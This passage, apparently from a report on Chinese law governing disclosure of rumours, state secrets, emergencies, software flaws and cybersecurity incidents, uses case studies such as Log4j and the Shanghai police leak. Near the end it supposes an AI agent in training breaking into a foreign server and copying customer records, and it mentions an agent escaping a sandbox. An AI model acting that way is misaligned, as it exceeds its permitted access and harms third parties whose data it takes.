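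Human Rights Watch's *China* (2015) warned that the new offence did not define a rumour clearly, and that the government could use it against people merely for departing from the official version of events. China Daily's *Law amendment to help quash rumors* (2015), an opinion article in the state press, answered such fears by saying that people who do not know their information is false commit no crime. China Daily is right about the wording of the law, but Human Rights Watch was more concerned with who decides what is false, which the wording does not settle. If an AI company denied its engineer's story, the police would have to decide whom to believe, and most of the evidence would be on the company's computers.

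### How the police use these powers

Most of the cases that the police publicise involve people who seem to have made things up. In a list published by Zhejiang Online (2025), a 25-year-old man claimed that a badly maintained chimney in Sichuan had started a large fire and caused casualties, and a 48-year-old man posted that an earthquake in Xinjiang had killed three people and damaged 65 homes. The police said both men wanted attention online. In October 2025 a man in Yunnan invented four deaths and 24 injuries after a real earthquake, and the police limited his punishment to a 300 yuan fine because he cooperated.

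If these accounts are accurate, the punishments were mild and the posts could have caused needless panic. But the accounts are poor evidence of how the police treat true information, because a police force is unlikely to publicize a case in which the person it punished was right.

That did happen to the eight people whom the Wuhan police punished for their messages about the pneumonia. Cases multiplied as the epidemic spread, and by late February 2020 the Ministry of Public Security had counted more than 5,000 involving "false and harmful" information. The total doesn't show how many of the posts were false, because the category could also include true information that the police considered harmful.

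On 28 January 2020, the Supreme People's Court published an article about the Wuhan messages on its social media account. According to the article, the new disease was not SARS, but the messages were not entirely made up, and China might have controlled the virus better if the public had believed them and started wearing masks and avoiding wildlife markets. The article recommended tolerating inaccurate information if it was basically true, the person sharing it meant no harm, and it did no serious damage.

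This was an unusually direct criticism of the police by the country's highest court, but the article lacked the binding force of the 2013 interpretation. The word "deliberately" in the 2025 revision also makes intent matter, but the police still make the first decision about what somebody intended.

### What counts as a state secret

Until 2005, the death toll from a flood or an earthquake could be a state secret. In September of that year, the secrecy authorities announced that death tolls from natural disasters were no longer state secrets. This removed a legal excuse for hiding deaths, but officials could still have a motive to hide them, as Zhengzhou's officials did in 2021. The change did not cover industrial accidents or technological failures.

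The main statute now is the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), in force since May 2024. Under it, a state secret is a matter that affects national security and interests, that an authority has classified by legal procedure, and that only a limited group may know for a limited time. Possible subjects include defence, diplomacy, criminal investigations, economic and social development, and science and technology, and the national secrecy administration can add others.

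State secrets have three levels, which the law's English version calls top secret, secret and confidential. They normally stay secret for at most 30, 20 and 10 years respectively, according to NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), which sets the old and new Chinese texts side by side.

Classification starts inside the organisation that produced the information. An employee proposes a secrecy level, and the head of the organisation or someone the head has chosen approves it. Central and provincial bodies can use all three levels, and city bodies only the lower two. They can also authorise other organisations to classify. If an organisation thinks a higher authority needs to decide, it must protect the information before asking. The information then stays hidden until the answer arrives, and the law sets no deadline for that.

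People who classify information are supposed to work from official catalogues. Under the secrecy administration's classification rules, *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), which took effect that May, each entry gives the secret's name, level and duration, and who may know it. The rules also require organisations to classify as little as possible. But the law requires the catalogues to be published only "within the relevant scope", so an engineer may be unable to check whether an AI failure is listed.

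Officials can also decide after a leak whether the material was secret. If investigators aren't sure, the national or provincial secrecy administration rules on it. Secret files should carry a mark, but a log that software has just written would not have one yet, and no article in the law excuses somebody who publishes an unmarked file. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) identifies the law's ambiguity as the main difficulty for businesses, because it lets the government choose whom to prosecute.

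The law firm also writes that a Party leading group under the Central Committee determines what is secret. The statute gives the Party body leadership over strategy, policy and major matters, but leaves the catalogues to the secrecy administration and central ministries. The two descriptions are compatible if the Party body steps in only for important cases, which could include a serious AI failure.

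Penalties for leaking a state secret start with workplace discipline and, under the Criminal Law, can reach seven years in prison. Giving one to a foreign organisation can bring life imprisonment or, in the gravest cases, death. An engineer who sent a classified log to a foreign newspaper would therefore risk far more than one the police accused of spreading a rumour. When a platform finds a post that appears to leak a secret, it must immediately stop transmitting the post, keep the records and report it, even if nobody has confirmed that the information is secret.

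### Could an AI company's log be classified?

The answer depends mainly on whom the laboratory works for.

Under the 2025 rules, only state bodies and organisations that handle state secrets classify information. A private company that trains a chatbot with its own money and does no secret work for the government therefore could not classify its own log. The log would be an ordinary business record, which the company could publish or, more probably, protect as a trade secret. Separate rules limit what it may publish about software flaws.

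The log could still become secret if the state got involved. Police and state security agencies can classify material within their own work, and criminal investigations are one of the listed subjects. If the agent had broken into a ministry's network, the log might also contain the ministry's secrets. In either case, the company might be free to discuss the accident at first but barred from doing so a few days later.

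A state-funded laboratory, such as one at a university, is harder to judge. No article makes research secret simply because the state paid for it, and a laboratory without classified projects is in a position close to the private company's. The managers of a laboratory with classified projects already have a secrecy office, trained staff and perhaps the power to classify, and "science and technology" is broad enough to cover a failure in an advanced model. They must also check information for secrets before publishing it.

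A manager who is unsure whether to classify the log will probably classify it. The law punishes both failing to classify a secret and classifying something that should be open, if the consequences are serious. But a leaked secret is an obvious embarrassment, while a wrongly classified file is unlikely to draw complaints because few people know it exists.

A military supplier's log of a failed weapons project would almost certainly be secret. The Central Military Commission decides what counts as a military secret. A company that researches or makes weapons needs a secrecy licence, which it can lose if it breaks the rules. Material produced while working on a classified project takes the project's classification level. If the authorities had classified an AI targeting system as "secret", the middle level, a log of its failure would normally be "secret" too, for up to 20 years. The company's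 consumer products would not become secret just because it had military customers.

Employees in secret posts need permission to travel abroad. After they leave those posts, they face limits on new jobs and foreign travel for a period, Radio Free Asia (2024) reported, citing Chinese state media. They must still keep the secrets after that period ends.

One safeguard limits the classification of embarrassing information. The State Council (2024) regulation implementing the state secrets law, in force since 1 September 2024, forbids state bodies to classify anything they are legally required to publish. This should protect the findings of an ordinary accident inquiry, since the work safety law requires their release. But if no law requires anyone to publish an AI company's log, the regulation does not stop an authorised body from classifying it.

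### Work secrets

The 2024 law also recognises work secrets, a category below state secrets. It covers matters that state bodies and organisations handling state secrets produce or obtain in their work, and whose release would have "certain adverse effects". The October 2023 draft covered only matters whose release would obstruct the organisation's work or damage national security or the public interest. The final text dropped this requirement and left the details to separate rules, so almost any awkward information might qualify.

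The clause worried foreign companies. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the revision mostly clarified the wording and did not increase the risks for business. The text supports this for a private AI company's own files, because the clause does not normally cover such a company. But once the company reports an incident, the CAC could treat its copy of the report as a work secret because it obtained the report in doing its job, even if nothing in it threatened national security. An official who then gave that copy to a journalist would be breaking the rules.

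### The Emergency Response Law

China also has a law that requires officials to release information about emergencies. The Emergency Response Law, whose June 2024 revision took effect that November, covers sudden natural disasters, accidents, public health events and "social security incidents", a category that includes unrest. To qualify, an event must cause or threaten serious harm to society and need emergency measures. The law would probably treat an AI agent shutting down a city's power supply as an accident, but it probably wouldn't cover a sandbox escape that engineers stopped within an hour.

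Governments and their departments must publish information about an emergency "promptly", but the law sets no deadline in hours. It does not expressly forbid companies or private individuals from publishing accurate information first, but it bans inventing or deliberately spreading false information. Officials must correct false or "incomplete" information that might affect social stability. This duty could lead to more disclosure if officials respond to an incomplete leak by releasing the rest, but they could also just call the leak misleading.

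The rules for reporting to higher authorities are firmer. A county government must report an emergency to the next level of government immediately, and may skip levels if necessary. A firm affected by an accident must report it to the county government. Nobody may delay, falsify, conceal or omit a report, tell others to do so, or obstruct someone else's report.

The penalties are uneven. Officials face discipline for late or false reports that have consequences. Firms face fines of up to 1 million yuan for failures such as ignoring a known danger or not organising a rescue, but not for concealment. A firm that hid an emergency would have to be penalised under another law, such as the accident regulation.

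Under the article on the press, governments should support news reporting and "supervision by public opinion", the usual Chinese phrase for journalism that criticises officials, and the media must be prompt, accurate, objective and fair. Governments must also "guide" the media under the same article, and under another they manage the reporting of forecasts and assessments once they have issued an alert. A reporter at the scene of an AI accident could quote the promise of support, but an editor who had just received a censorship directive would probably obey it.

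### Protection for people who report

Chinese law protects whistleblowers, mainly those who report to the government. Under the Emergency Response Law, anyone can complain that somebody has failed in their emergency duties. The authorities must investigate, tell the complainant the result, keep their identity confidential and protect their lawful rights. The 2025 law on public health emergencies goes further by protecting people from liability for reporting outbreaks. The police penalties law makes punishment heavier if an offender has retaliated against an informant, but that would not obviously help an engineer who simply lost their job.

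An engineer who discovers an emergency, or signs that one may be coming, has a legal duty to tell the local government or the responsible department at once, and the employer may not stop them. But an engineer who posts the same facts on Weibo, or sends them to a colleague as Ai Fen did, has no comparable protection.

Confidentiality also offers little protection at an AI company if only five engineers have seen a particular log and their managers can check who opened it. The secrets law forbids sending classified information over the internet, by unprotected phone or by ordinary post, so an engineer at a military supplier could break the law by using a public tip-off line to report a real danger.

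## Data breaches, software flaws and product failures, 2017–2026

In November 2021 a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a dangerous flaw in software that companies use worldwide and reported it to the people who could fix it. A month later China's industry ministry punished Alibaba Cloud for not telling the government in time.

A coding error or an unsecured database can go unnoticed for months, whereas customers notice when a chatbot insults them or a car crashes.

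### The two-day rule for software flaws

Since September 2021 a joint regulation of the industry ministry, the CAC and the police ministry has governed what people in China may do when they find a flaw that hackers could exploit. According to *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), a company that learns of a flaw in its own product must repair it promptly and report it to the industry ministry's online platform within two days. It must also warn customers who need to protect themselves and, if the flaw is in another supplier's component, tell that supplier. A company that refuses to correct a breach, or whose breach causes serious harm, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan.

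Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, says the deadline still applies and covers network operators as well as suppliers. Duan and Xie, however, list it only for suppliers. Most AI companies are both, so the difference matters little to them.

People who look for flaws in other companies' products have no deadline. The regulation encourages them to inform the supplier and the authorities, but it limits what they may publish:

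- They may not reveal a flaw before the supplier has dealt with it. If they think the public needs to know sooner, they must assess the flaw jointly with the supplier and leave publication to the two ministries.
- They may not publish details of flaws in networks or systems that an operator is currently using.
- They may not exaggerate the danger or release tools for an attack.
- During major national events, they need the police ministry's approval to publish anything about a flaw.
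- They may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's supplier.

Some of this is ordinary good practice. Researchers in other countries also usually wait until a flaw is fixed before publishing it, because earlier publication helps criminals. But the ban on discussing systems in use could keep patients from learning that their hospital's network is unsafe, and the rule on national events has more to do with politics than with computer security.

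### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

The flaw was in Log4j, a free program that developers have built into thousands of products to keep a record of what the software does. A feature that volunteers had added in 2013 let an attacker who got a particular line of text into the record make the computer fetch and run the attacker's code. American government analysts rated the flaw's severity 10 out of 10.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the report of a US government inquiry, gives the sequence of events:

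| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November | The Alibaba engineer e-mails the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit body behind Log4j, with a working example of the attack |
| 29 November | Apache begins reviewing code for a repair, on pages that anyone can read |
| 9 December | BoundaryX, a Chinese security firm, posts about the flaw on WeChat, and the engineer alerts Apache |
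| 10 December | Apache releases the repair early |
| 13 December | Alibaba tells the industry ministry |

The last date comes from the Chinese embassy in Washington. ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability* says a third party had already reported the flaw to the ministry on 9 December. The Chinese government therefore learned of the flaw 15 days after an American foundation did, and on the same day as WeChat's users.

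On 22 December Chinese reporters heard that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats. The next day the company said it had not realised at first how serious the flaw was, and promised to improve. The ministry published nothing about its decision, according to the South China Morning Post's *Apache Log4j bug*. When the American inquiry asked about the sanction, the Chinese government supplied a statement on Log4j but did not answer the question.

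It is doubtful that Alibaba broke the regulation. Log4j belonged to Apache, and the South China Morning Post pointed out that companies are only encouraged to report flaws in other people's software. In *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) say the duty seems to cover other companies' code as well, but they infer this from news of the sanction. On a narrower reading, if Alibaba Cloud had built Log4j into its own products, as many companies had, the flaw was in those products too, and the company had to tell both the ministry and Apache.

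The suspension may have had little to do with the regulation. The notice quoted by ZDNet said the company "did not effectively support" the ministry's work on cyber threats, which sounds like a complaint about a partner that fell short. The regulation lets researchers inform a product's supplier abroad, so telling Apache did not break it.

### What other companies would learn

The penalty was light, but membership of the partnership was a form of state recognition, and Caixin Global (2021) noted that Alibaba Cloud was increasingly seeking government agencies as customers. Alibaba said it had misjudged the danger, but it was penalised anyway. Another company's lawyers would probably conclude that it should tell the ministry within two days about any flaw that might be serious, whoever wrote the code.

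If Alibaba had followed that advice, the ministry would have known by 26 November, two weeks before a fix was available. The government could have used that time to protect important Chinese networks. This would have been valuable because, within days of the flaw becoming public, one American company was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second.

It could also have used the time to attack somebody else. Cary and Del Rosso found that the industry ministry has to share the reports with China's national computer emergency team, whose partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence agency. The security ministry also has its own database, to which 151 private companies supply at least 1,955 flaws a year. Cary and Del Rosso think the ministry almost certainly checks these flaws for use in hacking. The American inquiry shared the concern about early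 access, although it found no evidence that Chinese state hackers had exploited Log4j before 9 December.

The inquiry also raised the concern that researchers in China would stop warning foreign suppliers about flaws. Early evidence did not support this. In 2022 the Atlantic Council compared disclosures before and after the regulation and found a smaller and less consistent effect than it had expected. The same group also counted the acknowledgements that five large software companies attach to their fixes, and SC Magazine reported that this count tentatively showed no effect. These results make sense if researchers kept telling suppliers and began telling the ministry as well.

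After the regulation took effect, the state collected more reports of flaws, but the emergency team's own database, one of the state's main public sources, published fewer. In 2022 the database almost stopped publishing flaws in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations. Cary and Del Rosso suspect the team was waiting for flaws to be fixed before publishing them.

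Foreign companies have since become more careful about what they share. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Microsoft cut back the early warnings it gives to security firms in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to the government. Microsoft had been investigating whether a leak had led to attacks on its SharePoint software. It now gives these firms only general information, six hours before it releases fixes, and no examples of working attacks.

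An AI application is software, so its developer would presumably have to report a flaw that let outsiders take control of it. An agent's escape from a sandbox is an event, not a flaw, although a flaw may have made it possible. Separate rules from 2025 set deadlines for reporting incidents.

### The Shanghai police database

On 30 June 2022 a user called ChinaDan offered the personal data of a billion Chinese people for sale on a hackers' forum. The seller asked for 10 bitcoin, or about $200,000, for more than 23 terabytes of data that they claimed to have taken from the Shanghai police. The data included names, addresses, identity numbers and records of calls to the police.

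Xiong, Ritchie and Gan reported for CNN, in *Nearly one billion people in China had their personal data leaked*, that anyone who knew the database's web address had been able to open it without a password since at least April 2021. Vinny Troia, an American security researcher, found it around January 2022 and downloaded an index that appeared to cover nearly 970 million people. Bob Diachenko, a researcher in Ukraine, found it in April 2022. In mid-June his company saw that an intruder had copied and destroyed the data and left a demand for 10 bitcoin. The owners kept using the database until somebody closed it in the first days of July, after the offer to sell the data had drawn attention to it.

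The seller's total of one billion is unconfirmed, though Troia's index makes it plausible. At least some of the data were real. CNN confirmed more than two dozen entries from the seller's sample, and reporters from the Wall Street Journal and Vice contacted people listed in it, according to Global Voices' *Possible police database breach exposes at least 1 billion citizens’ personal data* (2022).

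The Shanghai government and police did not answer CNN's questions. Alibaba, which the seller named as the host, first said it was looking into the leak and two days later declined to comment. Experts told CNN that the owner of the data was at fault, not the host. By 6 July the authorities had neither confirmed nor denied the leak.

Censorship came more quickly. Fortune (2022) reported that Weibo blocked hashtags including "data leak" and "1 billion citizens' records leak", and that a search for "data breach" on Baidu, China's main search engine, returned little about the leak. A WeChat user with 27,000 followers claimed that police had called them in for questioning over a post. The Christian Science Monitor's *Shanghai data leak* also reported that searches for the subject were blocked.

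Unlike the families in Zhengzhou or Tianjin, most of the victims could not have known that anything had happened to them. This made an official warning more necessary, since criminals could use the records for fraud or blackmail. A central investigation could have blamed the Shanghai police, much as the State Council blamed Zhengzhou's officials that January. But the leak also showed how much information the police collect, and an official account would have drawn attention to files such as one on a Shanghai resident whom officers had summoned in 2018 for using Twitter.

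An analyst quoted in Dark Reading's *Big Questions Remain Around Massive Shanghai Police Data Breach* says breaches inside China rarely become public because the government censors reports about them. Foreigners found several of the breaches that did become public. In 2019 a Dutch researcher discovered an unprotected database on more than 2.5 million people in Xinjiang, a region in the far west under heavy police surveillance. More recently, a team that included Diachenko found 8.7 billion records about people in China on an open server, according to Biometric Update's *Massive data leak exposes over eight billion Chinese to ID theft risk*. That is several times China's population, so many people must appear in the records more than once.

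Organisations outside China also store data carelessly, and strangers discover it there too. In 2018 Troia found that a marketing firm in Florida had exposed data on hundreds of millions of Americans. The Shanghai case stands out because the data belonged to a police force, which stayed silent even after reporters had confirmed some of the records.

### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025 the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek became famous for a model that rivalled the best American ones at lower cost. Wiz, a foreign cloud-security firm, examined the company's security. Its researchers listed about 30 of DeepSeek's internet addresses and checked them for unusual entry points. Within minutes they found a database that anyone could read and control without a password.

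The DeepSeek database held more than a million log entries dating from 6 January, with users' conversations, secret access keys and details of how DeepSeek's internal services worked. Researchers at Wiz looked at its contents but avoided more intrusive tests. They alerted DeepSeek, which "promptly secured" the database, and Fortune (2025) reported that Wiz published its findings on 29 January.

By Wiz's account, DeepSeek responded well once it knew of the exposure, though Wiz doesn't say exactly how long the fix took. The account also doesn't establish how long the data had been exposed or whether anyone else had accessed it. Users can't tell, though DeepSeek may be able to from its own records.

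A researcher in China who found the same database would have been less free to publish the discovery. The 2021 regulation forbids publishing details of flaws in systems that a network operator is using, and DeepSeek's database fits that description well. The researcher could have reported the flaw to DeepSeek and the ministry, and DeepSeek would probably have fixed it just as fast, but users might never have heard of it.

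### Failures that customers could see

Companies have been much quicker to speak when customers had the evidence. In 2017 Tencent withdrew two chatbots from its QQ messaging service after users shared the bots' unpatriotic answers. One bot had answered "no" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. Tencent confirmed that it was adjusting the bots, which other companies had supplied, but did not discuss their answers.

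In 2024 a parent published an insulting reply from a children's smartwatch made by 360 to a question about the intelligence of Chinese people. The company's founder soon apologised and blamed an older version of the software that had taken its answers from websites. An apology was the safest course for both companies, because an AI product that insults the Party or the nation is a political problem as well as a technical one. Their quick apologies are weak evidence of how they would treat a failure that only engineers could recognise.

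The crash of a Xiaomi electric car in March 2025, which killed three people, was far more serious. The car was travelling on a motorway in Anhui province with its driver assistance on when it met a stretch closed for roadworks. The system warned of an obstacle, the driver took control, and seconds later the car hit a barrier. Xiaomi published an outline of the car's data within days, after people had begun discussing the crash online. Its account of what the software did in the last seconds came from its own records. In April the industry ministry called in carmakers and told them to stop exaggerating in advertisements what such systems could do. It also tightened control over software updates to cars already on the road.

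In August 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for sabotaging the training of an AI model. Customers could not see the failure, and the company did not announce it. Rumours of enormous losses spread online in October, and within days ByteDance confirmed the sabotage. It said that the reported damage was greatly exaggerated and that its commercial products had not been affected, but outsiders could not check its account.

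### Who spoke first

| Failure | Who made it public | What the company or authority did |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent's chatbots, 2017 | Users | Withdrew them |
| Log4j, 2021 | A Chinese security firm, 15 days after Apache knew | Alibaba told the ministry after 19 days |
| Shanghai police database, 2022 | An anonymous seller, after at least 14 months | The police gave no answer in the first week |
| 360's children's watch, 2024 | A parent | Apologised within days |
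| ByteDance's intern, 2024 | Online rumours, about two months after the dismissal | Confirmed it within days |
| DeepSeek's database, 2025 | Wiz | Closed it promptly |
| Xiaomi's car, 2025 | People online | Published data within days |

The cases broadly fit the idea that companies quickly admit failures their users can see, while failures known only to insiders come out through foreigners or leaks. Log4j fits less well, because an engineer at one Chinese firm voluntarily reported the flaw to a foreign organisation, and another Chinese firm made it public, apparently after studying the fix that Apache was preparing in the open.

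The second half of the idea is also nearly true by definition. If a company says nothing about a failure that only its staff know of, the public can learn of it only through a leak or an outsider's chance discovery. A better test is whether any company volunteered a failure that nobody else had noticed. None of these seven did, but all seven are well-known scandals, so the sample is biased. Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, keeps a public register of software flaws, so voluntary disclosure does happen, at least for smaller problems.

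The private companies responded within days once the evidence was public, even when it was embarrassing. The Shanghai police did not, perhaps because they had no customers to lose and could rely on the censors. If a company's AI agent failed while working for the police or another state body, that client might prefer silence and might decide for the company whether to say anything publicly.

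## The 2025 rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents

Since 1 November 2025, companies in China have had to report serious cyberattacks and computer failures to the authorities within a few hours. The deadlines come from the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, which the CAC issued that September. None of the 14 articles mentions AI, but the measures are the rules most likely to apply if a company's AI agent did damage.

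The Measures mostly add detail to older laws. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) notes that they create no new substantive duties, because the main ones were already in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The Measures add deadlines, a scale of severity and a single set of addresses for reports. The CAC said in a published question-and-answer text that prompt reports help to contain the damage and prevent "adverse social influence", and that the United States, the European Union, Australia and India also have mandatory reporting.

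### What counts as an incident

The Measures apply to network operators that build or run networks in China or provide services through them. *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a guide by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, says the law defines a network so broadly that a wide range of businesses qualify as network operators, whatever their industry. AI developers are certainly among them.

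Under the rules, a cybersecurity incident is an event that harms a network, an information system, or the data and business applications in it, and that also has a negative effect on the state, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, human action, a software flaw, a hardware fault or a natural disaster.

The operator then classifies the incident as general, relatively large, major or particularly major. An incident needs to reach only one of a level's thresholds to qualify for that level. Two guides set out the thresholds in detail: Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* and JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), which a Beijing law firm wrote for the Japanese trade promotion agency.

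| | Relatively large | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data leaked | 1 million people | 10 million | 100 million |
| Direct economic loss | 5 million yuan | 20 million | 100 million |
| Water, power or other essential services disrupted | 30% of a city's people, or 100,000 | 50% of a city's people, or 1 million | 50% of a province's people, or 10 million |
| Critical information infrastructure stops completely | 10 minutes (Latham & Watkins) or 30 minutes (JETRO) | 1 hour | 6 hours |
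| Illegal content spreads from a hacked website | 1,000 reposts or 10,000 views | 10,000 reposts or 100,000 views | 100,000 reposts or 1 million views |

Below these levels come general incidents, which pose some threat but reach none of the thresholds.

The last row shows how much the regulator cares about content. If hackers put illegal material on a company's main website and 10,000 people see it, the incident is as serious on this scale as a leak of a million people's personal data. The higher levels apply to more important websites, such as those of provincial governments and the central news media. According to Mondaq's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, the CAC can also decide for itself that such material has spread widely enough for the top level. An AI company might therefore have much less time to report that its hijacked chatbot insulted the Party than to report a leak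 of its users' conversations.

Each level also has a general description that includes other threats to national security, social order, the economy or the public interest. An AI failure that met none of the numerical thresholds could still qualify under that description, but the company would have to judge how serious the threat was.

### Whether minor incidents count

Latham & Watkins' lawyers think operators must report every incident that meets the definition, even one classed as "general", within the same deadlines. Most other lawyers disagree. Zhong Lun, Chambers and the Beijing firm that wrote JETRO's guide conclude that the duty begins with incidents classed as "relatively large". Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Releases Final Measures On Cybersecurity Incident Reporting* (2025) give the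 same interpretation.

The majority is almost certainly right that the reporting deadlines do not apply to general incidents. Article 4, as translated in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, requires operators to grade an incident first and then report it if it falls in one of the top three levels. The deadlines come after that condition, so they cover only those three levels. A company can still report a general incident voluntarily, because the CAC's online form has a box for them.

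The company grades the incident itself, at least at first. It has a reason to choose the lowest level, much as a city government had a reason to count nine dead miners instead of ten. Some of the thresholds are also hard to apply in the first few hours, when nobody knows how much money a break-in will cost. Counting log entries would not be enough to apply the data threshold either, because the million or more entries that DeepSeek exposed could have come from far fewer than a million people.

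### The deadlines

The one-hour deadline applies only to incidents that involve critical information infrastructure, and the government department that receives such a report must pass it on within 30 minutes. Several news reports got this wrong. Dissent (2025), in *China slaps 1-hour deadline on reporting serious cyber incidents*, relayed a report that network operators would have to report serious incidents within an hour. CADE's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents* also applied the one-hour deadline to all network operators, and gave them a 30-minute limit for the most critical events.

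The mistake may come from the draft of December 2023, which did set a general one-hour limit. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the reporting procedures changed in the final version. The CAC's question-and-answer text gives the deadlines now in force:

| Operator | First report | Onward report, if major or worse | Latest time for national CAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical information infrastructure | 1 hour, to the department that supervises the sector and the police | 30 minutes, to the national CAC and the Ministry of Public Security | 1½ hours |
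| Central Party and state departments and bodies directly under them | 2 hours, to the department's own cyberspace office | 1 hour, to the national CAC | 3 hours |
| All other operators | 4 hours, to the provincial CAC | 1 hour, to the national CAC | 5 hours |

The time limit for reporting probably starts when the operator becomes aware of the incident. A company that monitors its systems badly could therefore discover a break-in a month after it happened and still report it on time.

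Most AI companies would belong in the last row, since an operator counts as critical information infrastructure only if the authorities have told it that it does. News of a major incident at such a company should reach Beijing within five hours, two hours sooner than news of a mine accident with ten deaths. But the CAC sets no deadline for the provincial office to pass on news of a relatively large incident, so the office can do so when it chooses, or perhaps not at all.

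Operators must also follow any stricter rules for their own industry and promptly report suspected crimes to the police. Incidents that involve state secrets go through a separate system.

### What the report contains

A first report needs only the name of the organisation, a description of the affected system, and the basic facts of the incident. These include when and where it happened, how serious it was, what harm it did and how the organisation responded. If the attackers demand a ransom, the organisation must also give the amount and the payment method.

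The company must also report the probable cause, any further harm it expects, the flaws the intruder used, who the attacker might be, how it has preserved the evidence and whether it needs help. It can send these details later if it does not yet know them.

The deadline for this second report is unclear. China Law Library gives 24 hours and JETRO gives 72, while Zhong Lun and Latham & Watkins mention only a duty to supplement the report promptly. A note on JETRO's copy of the official form also gives 72 hours, so companies that use the form will probably follow that limit.

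Within 30 days of finishing its response, the company must send the authorities a longer report through the same channel as the first. This report must cover the causes, the harm, who was responsible and what the company has learned. For an AI accident, it would be the most useful document because it could explain why an agent behaved as it did.

That channel accepts reports in six ways: a telephone hotline (12387), a website, e-mail, fax, a mini-program inside WeChat, and the WeChat account of the national computer emergency team. The website and e-mail addresses also belong to that team. Individuals and outside organisations may use the channel too, so an engineer whose managers did not report an incident could call the hotline.

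Network operators' contracts must also require security and maintenance contractors to tell the operator about incidents and help report them. A contractor that notices an AI agent attacking another computer therefore has to tell the AI company. The Measures encourage outsiders to report incidents to the state but do not require the contractor to.

### Punishment and leniency

The Measures contain no fines and refer instead to existing laws. The most important is the Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature amended in October 2025 with effect from 1 January 2026. Under the old version, an operator that neglected its basic security duties faced a fine only if it refused to correct the problem or endangered network security. The authorities can now fine an operator for the violation itself. If the consequences are serious enough, such as a huge data leak or the partial failure of critical information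 infrastructure, the maximum fine is 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the company and 1 million yuan for a responsible individual.

Fines can be far higher if the incident also involves a violation of the Personal Information Protection Law. Zhong Lun gives the maximum as 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover.

Penalties are heavier if a late, incomplete, false or missing report leads to serious harm. The authorities may reduce or drop the punishment if the company had reasonable protection in place, followed its emergency plan, limited the damage and reported on time. China's general law on administrative penalties also requires lighter treatment for anyone who admits a violation that the authorities did not know about.

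Leniency for prompt reporting weakens the incentive that led officials to hide mine accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company faces a fine of 2 million yuan for weak security and another 3 million if it hides a break-in. Without leniency, reporting costs 2 million and being caught hiding costs 5 million, so hiding saves money on average if the chance of exposure is below 40%. If a prompt report cuts the first fine to 500,000 yuan, hiding saves money only if that chance is below 10%.

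The weakness of this leniency is that a company must have had good security to qualify, so careless companies, which have the most to hide, are the least likely to get it. The authorities can also refuse leniency, and a promise from the CAC would not protect a company from losing customers or government contracts. Those losses might matter more to an AI developer than the fine.

It is hard to tell how often the CAC will use these powers. JETRO's guide predicted stricter enforcement in 2026, but it also noted that many companies had still not carried out the basic security grading that the Cybersecurity Law has long required.

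### Telling the public and the victims

The Measures do not require a company or the CAC to tell the public about an incident. Every report they describe goes to a government office, the police or, if a contractor is reporting, the operator.

The data protection laws require companies to tell some of the people affected. Under Article 29 of the Data Security Law, an organisation that has a data security incident must promptly inform its users and the authorities. Article 57 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies when personal data has been leaked, altered or lost, or may soon be. The company must tell the people concerned which data is involved, why the incident happened or might happen, what harm could follow and how they can protect themselves.

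Under a large exception, a company need not notify people if its countermeasures have effectively prevented the harm, unless the authorities think there is still a danger and order it to notify them. If DeepSeek had concluded that nobody except Wiz had opened its database, it could have argued that it owed its users no warning.

The Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, appear to go a little further, because they also provide for notifying organisations harmed by a data incident. But all these duties are to particular victims, so a company could meet them with private messages, although a message to a million users would soon become public.

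Investors have no firm right to be told about cybersecurity incidents either. Cao and Zhang (2026) argue in *上市公司网络安全信息强制披露的逻辑基础与制度回应* that China should require listed companies to disclose them because voluntary disclosure has not worked. The stock exchanges have so far addressed disclosure through self-regulatory guidelines, which Cao and Zhang describe as exploratory.

### An AI agent breaks into a foreign server

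Suppose that an engineer at a private AI company in Chengdu, the capital of Sichuan province, reads a log at 9 a.m. on a Monday. It shows that an agent in training got into a foreign company's server overnight and copied its customer records. The Chinese company does not operate critical information infrastructure and does no secret work.

The company's lawyers would first have to decide whether this is a cybersecurity incident. The agent harmed an information system and the data in it, and the CAC's definition does not say that the system must be in China. CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* describes a break-in with stolen customer data as a typical case. But the event must also have a negative effect on "the state, society or the economy", and Latham & Watkins' lawyers take this to mean the Chinese state, society or economy.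 If they are right, an event that does harm only abroad does not meet the definition.

The lawyers could argue that the effects might not stay abroad. An accusation of Chinese hacking could turn into a diplomatic dispute, and the agent might have damaged the company's own network as it left. Neither argument is certain to succeed. The narrower reading of the rules seems more natural, so the company would have a respectable excuse for saying nothing.

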